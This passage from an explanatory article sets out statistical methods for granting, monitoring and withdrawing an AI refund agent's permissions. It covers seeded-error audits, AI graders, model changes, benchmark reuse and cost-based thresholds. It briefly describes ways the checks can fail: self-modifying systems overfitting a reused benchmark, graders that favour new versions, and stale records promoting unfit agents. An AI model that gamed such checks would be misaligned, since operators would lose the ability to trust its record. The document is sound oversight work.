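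The shop can estimate its miss rate by putting refunds it knows are wrong into the review queue. It must block their payment and leave them out of the agent's record. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for the people who oversee AI companies' internal agents, and say no company has published one. They cite as precedents US airport security, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the testers already know.

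A precise estimate takes many seeded errors. If a reviewer misses 9 of 30, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 46%. If the reviewer misses 30 of 100, the estimate is the same and the upper limit falls to 38%. Seeding is much quicker than waiting for real errors, because at a typical error rate of 1%, the shop would need to review about 10,000 ordinary refunds to come across 100 of them.

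Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A shop that seeds only wrong amounts will learn little about whether its staff notice a misread returns policy. Seeding copies of errors that customers later reported would help, although it leaves out the kinds that nobody has noticed.

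### Combining AI graders with human labels

An AI grader can check every refund at low cost, but its mistakes matter more when the agent's errors are rare. Suppose a grader correctly classifies 80% of wrong refunds and 80% of correct ones. It will flag 23% of refunds from an agent with a 5% error rate and 20.6% from an agent with a 1% error rate. The two flag rates are almost the same because most flags are false alarms.

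The grades still provide some evidence if the shop knows the grader's error rates. A flag multiplies the likelihood ratio for a fit agent by 0.206/0.23, or about 0.90, and an unflagged refund multiplies it by 0.794/0.77, or about 1.03. For an agent at the good rate, about 15 of these grades provide as much evidence as one perfect human review.

If a person then checks a flagged refund and finds it correct, the shop multiplies the ratio by 1.16. The two factors combine to 0.90 × 1.16, or about 1.04, the same as for a correct refund that went straight to a person. The second factor includes only the evidence that the human label adds to the grade, so the shop doesn't count the same evidence twice.

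Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, build a sequential test called SCALE on this principle. For each item, it chooses at random between a human label and an AI grade, with probabilities that depend on the score so far. After an AI grade, it may also request a human label, most often when that label would be most informative. The test stops at SPRT-style boundaries. It reserves part of alpha and beta for a fixed-size test in case the items run out first, so both error limits hold overall.

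In simulations, the researchers tested rates of 10% and 20% using a grader with the same 80% accuracy. When a human label cost ten times as much as an AI grade and both error limits were 1%, SCALE cost 36% less than the cheaper of human-only and AI-only testing. With limits of 0.01%, it cost 39% less. SCALE saved essentially nothing when a human label cost twice as much as an AI grade, because people could do nearly all the work. The same was true when a human label cost 50 times as much, because the AI could do nearly all the work.

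The grader's error rates are usually unknown. Ham and colleagues estimate them from a pilot in which a person and the AI label the same items, then widen the boundaries to allow for the uncertainty. The pilot continues until it contains at least m items of each kind, and it adds at most 1/m² to each error probability, or 0.04 percentage points for m = 50.

For the refund agent, however, finding 50 wrong refunds at a 1% error rate would take about 5,000 human reviews, while the ordinary SPRT needs 105 on average. The pilot makes sense only if the shop can reuse it for many tests, and only while the grader's accuracy stays the same. The method also assumes that items are independent and that human labels are exact, so it can't correct for a reviewer who overlooks errors.

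Random audits let people use an AI grader without knowing its accuracy. If the grader marks 3% of all refunds as errors, and people checking a random sample of 100 find two more errors than the grader did in that sample, the corrected estimate is 5%. A poor grader makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the human labels are right.

### Errors that come in clusters

Agents' errors often come in groups. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, analysed 163 coding-agent sessions from five software projects. They fitted a Hawkes model, in which each error temporarily changes the predicted rate of further errors, and compared it with a model that used the same background information but ignored earlier errors.

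On 78 sessions held out from the fitting, the Hawkes model's log-likelihood was 15.3 higher, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 25.2. Part of that gain came from predicting the type of error; the gain for timing alone was 10.0. The held-out sessions contained 52 errors, 31 of them in eight sessions. The model with memory also did better on a second dataset of 950 agent runs.

Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They had already examined the data and tried other settings, and an earlier split with only 26 test sessions gave a smaller gain whose 95% interval included zero. The clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since some sessions may be harder. Either way, clustered actions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

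The design effect estimates how much less. If each task contains m actions and the correlation between errors in the same task is ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample = number of actions / design effect.

Here ρ is 0 if errors within a task are unrelated, and 1 if a task's actions are always all right or all wrong. The table applies this to 150 refunds in 15 tasks of ten, with promotion if at most three are wrong. The last column assumes that error rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution:

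| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Chance of promoting a 5% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 150 | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 79 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 41 | 24% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 15 | 46% |

These correlations are illustrative, because Yan and colleagues don't report one. A shop can estimate its own correlation from past tasks, but it needs many tasks with errors for a reliable estimate.

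### Testing whole tasks

The shop can avoid most of this problem by treating each task as one observation and counting it as wrong if it contains any error. With ten refunds per task and a correlation of 0.1, about 30% of tasks contain an error if the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, compared with 7% if it gets 1% wrong. An SPRT on these two rates promotes a flawless agent after 11 tasks. That takes 110 refunds instead of the original test's 71, but the result no longer depends on errors within a task being independent.

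Whole tasks are also a better unit when one early mistake ruins later work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the first error in 95 failed runs. The median first error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the first error and visible failure was 67% of the run. If a reviewer marks only the first error in such a run, the record will contain many apparently clean steps that build on it. The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents fail.

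Testing whole tasks can also account for the reviewer's corrections. If the shop counts a task as failed whenever a person had to intervene, the agent gets no credit for the later steps that the correction made possible.

The approach is less useful when tasks are long and infrequent, because the shop may wait months for enough of them. It also treats one wrong refund in a task the same as ten. A betting test can score each task by the share of its refunds that were wrong, which keeps the original 5% limit if all tasks are the same size. Tasks that depend on the same returns policy or faulty tool should still count as one batch.

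## When the agent, its tools or its tasks change

The promotion tests treat the record as evidence about one agent doing one kind of work. If the shop replaces the model behind its refund agent, or starts selling abroad, part of the record describes a situation that no longer exists. The shop then has to decide how much of the old evidence to keep using.

### Announced and unannounced changes

An announced change is one the operator knows about when it happens, such as a new model, a rewritten prompt, an extra tool or a cleared memory. The operator can end the old test that day and start a new one. The operator learns of an unannounced change only through monitoring or complaints, and does not know when it happened.

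Model providers may change a model to make it safer or cheaper to run, often without notice, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints (the addresses through which software calls a model) for more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, which averages roughly one change every 20 months for each of the 189 endpoints. The researchers had no list of real changes to compare with, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

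An agent can also get worse while its model stays the same. In August 2025, an update to the software that runs Anthropic's models lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025). A shop with 50 refunds a week would have processed about 17 in that time, far too few for its CUSUM to detect a rise to a 5% error rate. In the spring of 2026, users complained for two months that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic attributed this to three faults in the software around the model, one of which kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning and made it seem forgetful (Willison, 2026). A model's version number is therefore not enough to identify the agent that earned a record.

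A change in the mix of customer requests can cause the same problem. Suppose the refund agent gets 0.5% of domestic refunds wrong and 10% of foreign ones. If 5% of refunds are foreign, its overall error rate is about 1%. If the foreign share rises to half, the error rate rises to 5.25%, which makes the agent unfit even though nobody has changed it.

Detectors that use few tokens can alert operators to some unannounced changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* tests a method on 131 endpoints that looks for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two next words, so that even a tiny change to the model alters the answer. Such a detector doesn't show whether the agent is handling refunds worse, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that operators also need their own tests and rules for responding to updates.

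### How an old record can promote an unfit agent

Suppose the agent's first 100 refunds are domestic and all correct. The shop then gives it only foreign refunds, and it has an 8% chance of getting each one wrong. Under the rule that allows three errors in 153 refunds, the agent still has a 38% chance of promotion. If it makes exactly three errors, its error rate is 2.0% overall but 5.7% on the 53 foreign refunds. If all 153 refunds were foreign, its chance of promotion would be about 0.1%.

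The SPRT has the same weakness. After 50 clean refunds, the likelihood ratio is 7.9 and the agent needs only 21 more clean refunds for promotion. If the shop then installs a model with a 5% error rate without resetting the ratio, that model has a 42% chance of promotion instead of 5%. By the betting argument, starting at 7.9 instead of 1 makes the model about eight times as likely to reach the upper boundary.

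### Discarding or discounting the old record

The simplest response is to reset the score to zero. The new version then needs at least 71 clean refunds, and the 5% limit applies to it in full. As with any test, the risk grows with each restart. If the shop tests six unfit versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is about 26%. A reset should also require a real change, because otherwise a team could escape a refusal by rewording the prompt.

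Discarding everything seems wasteful after a small change. The shop could instead keep a share w of the old score:

starting score = w × old score.

For the agent with 50 clean refunds, the choice of w has these effects:

| Share of old score kept | Further clean refunds needed | Chance of promoting a new version with a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71 | 5% |
| 25% | 58 | 9% |
| 50% | 46 | 15% |
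| 100% | 21 | 42% |

To restore the 5% limit, the shop would have to raise the promotion boundary by the full score it carried over, which would cancel the saving. Carrying evidence forward therefore helps only if the shop has reason to think the new version resembles the old one. A cautious shop could cap the credit at 17 clean refunds, which would roughly double the false-promotion probability.

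Several proposals discount evidence by age. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), an agent's certified score falls according to

current score = certified score × e^(−λ × time since certification),

where λ is the decay rate. Random audits supplement the decay. The paper describes this decay as slow at first and then faster, but an exponential does the reverse and loses the most in the first days. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies the same formula to add-on skills that nobody has updated. Its default rate of 0.01 per day halves trust every 69 days.

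Elapsed time is a poor substitute for knowing what changed, since a provider can replace a model overnight or leave it alone for a year. The formula does suit hidden changes that occur at random, because e^(−λt) is then the probability that none has happened yet. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) recommends estimating the decay rate from data and timing recertification accordingly. The endpoint study's 37 suspected changes imply a rate of about 0.0016 per day, or a half-life of about 14 months. That estimate leaves out changes to tools and customers, so a real agent's record probably becomes outdated faster.

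### Retesting and comparing versions

The shop can get an answer much sooner by keeping a set of old refunds whose correct outcomes it knows. A new version could work through 153 of them in an afternoon without paying anyone, with the usual limit of three errors. The result is valid for current work only if the stored refunds are a random sample of the kind the agent handles now and nobody used them to tune the new version.

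Running both versions on the same refunds gives a more sensitive comparison. Let f be the number of refunds that the new version fixes and b the number that it breaks. Refunds that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each fix or break would be like a coin toss, so the p-value for an improvement is

P(at least f heads in f + b tosses).

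If fixes and breaks were equally likely, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer breaks among 18 changes would be 1.5%. A result of 14 fixes and 4 breaks is therefore good evidence that the new version is better than the old one, though it may still be unfit. The four breaks are also worth examining. *Test Before You Deploy* cites research on these "negative flips", which can occur even when an update improves average performance.

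Often the shop only wants assurance that an update hasn't made things much worse. A non-inferiority test takes as its null hypothesis that the new version's error rate exceeds the old one's by at least a chosen margin. For a large sample of n refunds, an approximate 95% upper limit on the increase is

(b − f + 1.645 × √(b + f)) / n.

Suppose the shop runs both versions on 2,000 stored refunds with a margin of one percentage point. The new version mishandles 18 refunds that the old one handled correctly, and corrects 12 that the old one mishandled. The estimated increase in the error rate is 0.3 points, and the update passes because the upper limit, 0.75 points, is below the margin. If both versions had a 1% error rate and their errors were unrelated, the shop would need about 1,700 refunds for a 90% chance of passing.

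That is far more than the 105 refunds the SPRT needs on average for a 1% agent, because distinguishing 1% from 2% is much harder than 1% from 5%. The SPRT is usually the better choice for a permission decision. A non-inferiority test suits an operator who has a large stored set and wants to preserve quality well above the minimum.

### How quickly models are replaced

An agent's track record has to build up faster than the agent changes. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released 14 flagship models in the 265 days to 22 September 2026, or one every 19 days. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 came out about two months apart, on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September.

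Customers seem to adopt new models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel in which models had a half-life of six weeks and most AI traffic ran on models less than two months old.

If a new model arrives every two months, a shop with 50 refunds a week can test an agent with a 1% error rate using the SPRT in about two weeks and still have time to use the result. A shop with fewer than about 12 refunds a week would, on average, still be testing when the next model arrived. Stricter standards take longer. If the intolerable error rate is 0.5%, even the 598 clean actions in Taneja and Weber's table would take 12 weeks at 50 refunds a week.

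Operators don't have to adopt every release. A shop that stays on one version for six months can collect about 1,300 refunds on it, but it misses any improvements released in that time. Using stored refunds avoids this trade-off if the shop keeps them representative, because their number doesn't depend on how long the new model has been running.

### How small approvals add up

Quality can decline over a series of non-inferiority tests even if the conclusion of every test is correct. If the shop compares each update with the version before it and tolerates a rise of one percentage point in the error rate each time, four updates can take the agent from 1% errors to 5%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep.

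Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the problem after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update medical software under rules agreed in advance. They simulated software that classifies patients as having a condition or not. An update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity (the share of real cases detected) or specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) and reduced neither by more than five percentage points.

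In one simulation, each proposed update worsened one measure by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25, taking turns between the two. Each step looked acceptable, but two steps together lowered both measures. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final approved version:

| Policy | Approves an update if it is acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Ups and downs |
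|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing: no updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Anything: all updates allowed | Useless in the end | 71.1% |
| Reset | The current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Every version approved so far | 77.7% | 79.9% |

When performance declined steadily, Reset approved nine updates on average and lost about seven points. Baseline prevented that loss, but in the second simulation it allowed earlier improvements to be lost, because the agent could get much worse after improving and still beat the original version.

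BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving time window. Each new comparison uses part of an error budget, much like alpha spending, and the policy recovers that part when the comparison leaves the window. BABR also gains budget when a version proves clearly better than the last benchmark. These safeguards slow good updates a little. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity over the run averaged 75.7% with BABR and 77.1% with Reset, though both ended at about 80%.

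The guarantees depend on a stable ranking of versions. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking change over time, BAC ended at 63% sensitivity, compared with 77% for software that never changed. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

For permissions, the shop's fixed 5% limit works much like Baseline. Losing an earlier improvement doesn't make the agent unfit. A shop that also wants to keep its gains should compare updates with both the limit and the best version it has approved.

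### Reusing one benchmark

A fixed set of test tasks becomes less informative the more people reuse it. If the shop's developers see which stored refunds a version got wrong, they can write prompts that fix those particular refunds without making the agent better at handling others. AI systems that modify themselves face this problem constantly, because they may test hundreds of changes on the same benchmark.

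*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called REUSE. In each round, an AI model proposes several modifications to a system, and the software tests them against the current version on a fixed task set and adopts at most one. The researchers call this adoption a promotion, although it changes the system's version, not its permission level. They call a promotion false if the adopted change doesn't improve performance on the wider population of tasks.

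Such mistakes have three causes. Choosing the best of several candidates favours lucky ones, and testing in many rounds gives more chances for a lucky result. The third cause, which is harder to correct, is that later candidates depend on earlier results from the same tasks. The usual tests assume that the candidate and the tasks are independent, so they no longer apply.

REUSE tells the proposer only which candidate it adopted, if any, and keeps all scores secret. The proposer can then learn about the test tasks only through the history of decisions. For any one possible history, the next candidates are fixed without reference to the tasks, so an ordinary test is valid. REUSE covers every possible history by dividing alpha among them. In round t, after p adoptions and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets

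alpha / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)],

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds led to an adoption.

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − alpha, every change adopted during the whole run is a real improvement. It assumes that the test tasks are a random sample not used in development and that the proposer receives no information beyond the decisions.

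Each comparison's share of alpha shrinks very fast, but the evidence required grows much more slowly. With an alpha of 5% and eight candidates, a comparison in the first round gets 0.16%. If REUSE used all of that for the fixes-and-breaks test, a candidate would need ten fixes and no breaks to pass. In round 100, after three adoptions, the share is about 4 in 10^16, and a candidate would need 52 fixes and no breaks.

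The researchers tested REUSE on a system that classifies forest types from map data. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and a separate set of 50,000 examples showed which adopted changes really helped. These are the results of 30 runs with 2,000 test tasks:

| Method | Adoptions per run | False adoptions in all runs | Final improvement, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
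| Adopt the best-scoring candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Ordinary 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Alpha split evenly over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

About a fifth of the changes the simplest method adopted did not help, but its final system was as good as REUSE's, so those changes evidently did little lasting damage in this task. They would matter more if each adoption were expensive or could introduce a safety problem.

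REUSE's lead over the even split is puzzling because, with eight candidates per round, its threshold for every adoption after the first is stricter than the even split's. Sun and colleagues also allow a version that uses development data to pick one candidate before the test. That version permits much looser thresholds, which might explain REUSE's lead.

The shop can use the main idea without the formula. It could keep its stored refunds away from the developers, report only a pass or a fail, and regularly replace old refunds with newly reviewed ones.

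### Evidence-governed adoption

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, collects new test data for every candidate, which takes more resources. The team first freezes the candidate, which must then improve at least one main objective by a useful amount without any protected ability falling too far below that of a fixed reference version. It must also pass checks, such as limits on tools, and then a small trial on live work.

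The proposal allows for a grader that favours the new version. On a second sample, the team compares the grader's results with those of a trusted procedure, such as careful human review. With scores from 0 to 1, the lower limit on the real improvement is

average gain − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − average grader bias − √(8 ln(1/e) / m),

where n and m are the sizes of the two samples and e is the error allowance for each part. For the j-th candidate and R measures, e is 3 × alpha / (π² × j² × R). These allowances never add up to more than alpha, however many candidates the team tests.

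Lonkar's example has a first candidate with one main objective, two protected abilities and an alpha of 5%, which makes e about 0.5%. The example gives no scores, so suppose that each sample contains 20,000 tasks, the required gain is 0.05 and the largest tolerable loss is 0.20. The two square-root terms are then 0.023 and 0.046. If the grader measures a gain of 0.15 and its average bias is 0.02, the lower limit is 0.15 − 0.02 − 0.023 − 0.046 = 0.061. This is above the required gain, so the main objective passes.

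If the first protected ability falls by 0.02 and there is no grader bias, the lower limit on its change is −0.089, which also passes. If the second falls by 0.15, its lower limit is −0.219. This is just beyond the tolerated loss, so the team keeps the old version despite the gain elsewhere.

Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates each, using no real agent and a grader that overstated improvements by 0.25. Without the correction for bias, 2,997 campaigns accepted a harmful candidate; with it, none did. But when the calibration sample understated the bias, all 3,000 campaigns accepted a harmful candidate.

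The main obstacle is sample size, which makes Lonkar's rules more useful to the refund shop than the calculations. To detect a gain 0.10 above the threshold, Lonkar's planning formula requires about 85,000 observations per measure for the first candidate and 158,000 for the tenth. The formula protects against the worst case for any score between 0 and 1, so it doesn't require fewer observations when errors are rare.

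One of those rules deals directly with bio-creep. When a team replaces the reference version, it must test the new reference against the old one with a stated tolerance. The total possible loss is the sum of those tolerances plus the tolerance for the current version. If the shop allows half a point for each of two replacements and one point for the current version, the agent can be at most two points worse than the original, provided all the tests were right and the mix of tasks stayed the same.

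### Evidence that expires or stops applying

Software that controls permissions can also withdraw them as soon as the evidence supporting them no longer applies. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls for explicit expiry conditions, which list the changes that invalidate earlier results and the retesting each change requires.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, build such conditions into the permission itself. Each grant lists the kinds of change it can survive, and an outside monitor suspends it after any other kind. The grant also has a fixed ceiling. Good results can unlock more permissions below the ceiling, but only a new decision by the user can raise it. Four of their six classes of change translate easily to the shop:

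| Kind of change | Example at the shop | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt or memory | A new model reads the returns policy | Measure the agent again |
| Capability | The agent gains a tool for cancelling orders | Work out again what it can affect, and reduce its permissions or ask for a new grant |
| Delegation | A second agent starts checking receipts | Give the second agent narrower permissions, tied to that task |
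| Phase of the task | The agent moves from drafting refunds to paying them | Require separate permission for the new step |

The last row applies even if the agent's software hasn't changed. For example, a long record of good drafts doesn't justify giving an agent permission to make payments.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes evidence that is no longer valid from evidence that is valid but doesn't apply to current conditions. In one test with a simulated trading agent, the market entered conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered. The agent hadn't changed, but the system cut its order limit from $10,000 to $1,000 and withdrew live trading. When the market returned to normal, the old evidence applied again and the system restored the permissions.

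The refund shop could do the same by keeping separate records for domestic and foreign refunds. If foreign orders surged, staff would then handle the foreign refunds, and the agent would keep the permissions it had earned for domestic ones.

The trading system also gives each set of permissions a version number, which changes whenever the permissions do. In another test, an order had been approved under the old number, and the system rejected it before it reached the simulated broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the permissions. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but someone still has to specify which evidence depends on which conditions, and the system can't react to a change that nobody detects.

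Expiry rules can also trigger too easily. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests for renewed approval tire people out and lead them to grant broad, lasting permissions. Similarly, an organization that required a full retest after every corrected typo in a prompt would probably soon stop retesting.

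## Setting the thresholds when a false promotion costs more

The refund shop set alpha at 5% and beta at 10% because those figures are customary. It could instead derive both from what each mistake costs.

When a shop promotes an unfit agent, it loses money on the agent's wrong refunds until it demotes the agent. With a 10% audit rate, an agent with a 5% error rate issues about 84 wrong refunds before the CUSUM alarm. If each wrong refund costs the shop $50, the false promotion costs about $4,200. If the shop sells cameras and loses $1,200 per wrong refund, it costs about $100,000.

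Refusing to promote a fit agent costs $5,200 a year in staff reviews, at $2 per review and 50 refunds a week. A false demotion costs less because it tends to be temporary. Testing a fit agent also costs money, because staff review refunds that the agent could have paid alone.

### Deriving alpha from the costs

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the general problem of when to stop sampling and act, given a cost for each observation and for each wrong action. For the shop, let p be the current probability that the agent is unfit, L the loss from a false promotion, M the loss from a missed one and c the cost of a review. The lowest expected cost from this point on, V(p), is the smallest of three numbers:

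promote now: p × L

refuse now: (1 − p) × M

review one more refund: c + the average of V after the next result.

A computer can solve this by working backwards from a distant deadline. The solution is an SPRT, in line with Wald and Wolfowitz's cost argument.

A good approximation to the best alpha doesn't need a computer. Let q be the probability that a candidate is unfit before the test, and K the average gain in the score per review of a fit agent, which is 0.0247 for the refund agent. A fit agent needs about ln(1/alpha)/K reviews to reach the promotion boundary. The part of the expected cost that depends on alpha is therefore

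q × alpha × L + (1 − q) × c × ln(1/alpha) / K.

A smaller alpha lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best balance:

alpha = c × (1 − q) / (q × L × K).

Suppose a review costs $2, 30% of candidates are unfit, and a false promotion costs $100,000. Then alpha is 2 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 100,000 × 0.0247), or about 0.19%. For the shop that loses $4,200 on a false promotion, the formula gives 4.5%, so the customary 5% is about right.

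Alpha also depends on the share of candidates that are unfit. If 90% were unfit, the camera shop's alpha would fall to 0.009%, and if only 10% were, it would rise to 0.73%. Alpha changes because the shop promotes an agent at the same point in each case, once the probability that the agent is unfit has fallen to c/(L × K), or about 0.08%.

The same reasoning gives a formula for beta, with M in place of L, the two prior probabilities swapped, and 0.0413 as the information per review of an unfit agent. If refusing a fit agent costs $5,200, beta should be about 0.4%, far below the customary 10%. This calculation uses a cost of $2 for each review of an unfit agent. If staff would have to review the agent's refunds anyway, continuing the test only delays finding a replacement, and beta could be lower still.

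### The logarithmic price of strictness

The number of reviews depends on the logarithm of alpha, so a much stricter test needs only moderately more reviews. For the refund agent, cutting alpha a hundredfold adds ln(100)/0.0247, or about 186 reviews on average for a fit agent, which cost $372 at $2 each.

The table uses the strict promotion boundary of ln(1/alpha), with q at 30% and c at $2:

| Loss from a false promotion | Best alpha | Clean refunds for a flawless agent | Average reviews for a 1% agent |
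|---|---|---|---|
| $4,200 | 4.5% | 76 | about 125 |
| $10,000 | 1.9% | 97 | about 160 |
| $100,000 | 0.19% | 153 | about 255 |
| $1 million | 0.019% | 208 | about 350 |
| $10 million | 0.0019% | 264 | about 440 |

The loss in the last row is more than 2,000 times the loss in the first, but the test is only about three and a half times as long. If the camera shop kept its alpha at 5%, it would expect to lose $1,500 per candidate to false promotions. Lowering alpha to 0.19% reduces that to $57 and adds about $185 in review costs.

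The $57 is the same in every row because alpha is inversely proportional to the loss. When the possible loss is larger, almost all of the operator's added cost therefore comes from extra reviews.

Reviews also take time, which may matter more than their price. At 50 refunds a week, 255 reviews take about five weeks. If a new model arrives every two months, the camera shop has only three or four weeks left to benefit from the promotion.

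### When the loss is uncertain or falls on other people

Nobody knows the loss from a false promotion precisely, but overestimating it is cheaper than underestimating it. If the true loss is $100,000 and the shop guesses $10,000, its alpha will be ten times too high, and the mistake will cost about $380 per candidate. If it guesses $1 million, the mistake will cost about $80 per candidate. When the guess is off by a factor of 100, underestimating costs about $5,300 per candidate and overestimating costs about $205.

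A shop with a range of guesses about the loss from a false promotion should use the average, which can be far above the typical loss. Suppose 99 false promotions in 100 cost $10,000 each, and the other costs $10 million because the agent also pays out a fraudster's whole backlog of claims. The average is about $110,000, so alpha should be 0.17%, compared with 1.9% if the shop planned for the typical loss.

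If the possible loss has no limit, the average loss may be infinite, in which case the formula gives an alpha of zero and the agent is never promoted. Usually the average is finite but depends almost entirely on a guess about a disaster that has never happened, so limiting the possible damage is more useful than refining the guess.

A very small alpha also overstates the protection against false promotions when reviewers miss errors. If they miss 30% of errors, a test with a nominal alpha of 0.19% promotes an agent with a 5% error rate about 6% of the time. Cutting the nominal alpha by another factor of 100 lowers the real probability only to about 0.8%. The shop would then gain more by measuring how many errors its reviewers miss than by lowering alpha further.

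An operator may also leave out losses that other people bear. Suppose the agent's mistakes cost $100,000 in total, but $90,000 of that falls on customers whose valid claims it rejects. A shop that counts only its own $10,000 will choose an alpha of 1.9%. Lowering alpha to 0.19% would cost the shop about $80 per candidate and save its customers about $460. The shop has no financial reason to do this unless a regulator, a court or a contract makes it pay for the customers' losses.

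### Cost-based thresholds in drug trials

Drug regulators face a similar choice, and the balance of harms sometimes justifies a looser test. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the alpha that would minimise expected harm to patients for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States. The usual one-sided alpha is 2.5% for every disease.

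They measured harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set the harm of approving an ineffective drug at 0.07 per patient, an estimate based on the adverse effects of medical treatment in general. They set the harm of rejecting an effective drug at the severity of the disease, which they calculated from deaths and years lived with disability. They also counted harm during the trial, because patients who take an ineffective drug suffer its side effects and each additional participant delays an effective drug for everyone else. They assumed each drug had a 50% chance of working.

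| Disease | Severity | Best number of patients per group | Best alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The journal version (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) has the same title and gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

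For pancreatic cancer, wrongly rejecting a drug does about ten times as much harm as wrongly approving one. The camera shop is in the opposite position, because staff can already do the work of a refused agent, while a false promotion costs about 19 times as much as a year of that work. An operator with nobody to do the work might be closer to the cancer case. For example, if an agent is meant to block cyberattacks overnight, when no staff are on duty, every night of further testing leaves the network exposed, which makes c large and raises the best alpha.

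The drug calculation is open to dispute because it treats the side effects of all drugs as equally harmful. But Montazerhodjat and Lo's central point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A fixed 2.5% threshold implies a judgment about how harmful a false approval is relative to a false rejection, and the same judgment can't be right for both pancreatic and prostate cancer.

### Errors too rare to test for

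Strict thresholds add little review work only when errors are reasonably common. Suppose the shop worries about one particular error, such as the agent emptying the shop's payment account, and could not tolerate it even once in 100,000 refunds. By the zero-error formula, excluding that rate at an alpha of 5% takes about 300,000 clean actions. At 50 refunds a week, that would take 115 years and cost $600,000 in reviews.

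The required clean run grows with the logarithm of 1/alpha, but in inverse proportion to the intolerable error rate. Cutting alpha by a factor of 100, from 5% to 0.05%, makes the run about 2.5 times as long, while cutting the intolerable error rate by the same factor makes it 100 times as long.

The cost formula also fails here. If the good rate is again a fifth of the intolerable one, K is about 0.000005. With the camera shop's other figures, the formula gives an impossible alpha of nearly 1,000%, which means that testing costs more than it could save. The shop has to decide without a test. The expected loss is $30,000 (30% of $100,000) from promoting and $3,640 (70% of $5,200) from refusing, so the shop should refuse.

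Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, observing a single failure would take about 10 billion hours of running time, which is over a million years for one copy or 114 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

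Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data on one program whose failure rate fell with each repair. They estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the standard, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did similar arithmetic for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, that would take 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

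Less severe events are much easier to test because they are more common. Reported crashes were about 170 times as common as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles would be enough to check injury and crash rates. An operator can likewise count near misses, such as attempts to pay more than the order was worth. But these counts are only indirect evidence about the risk of disaster, because a new kind of driver or agent may have fewer small accidents and more disasters.

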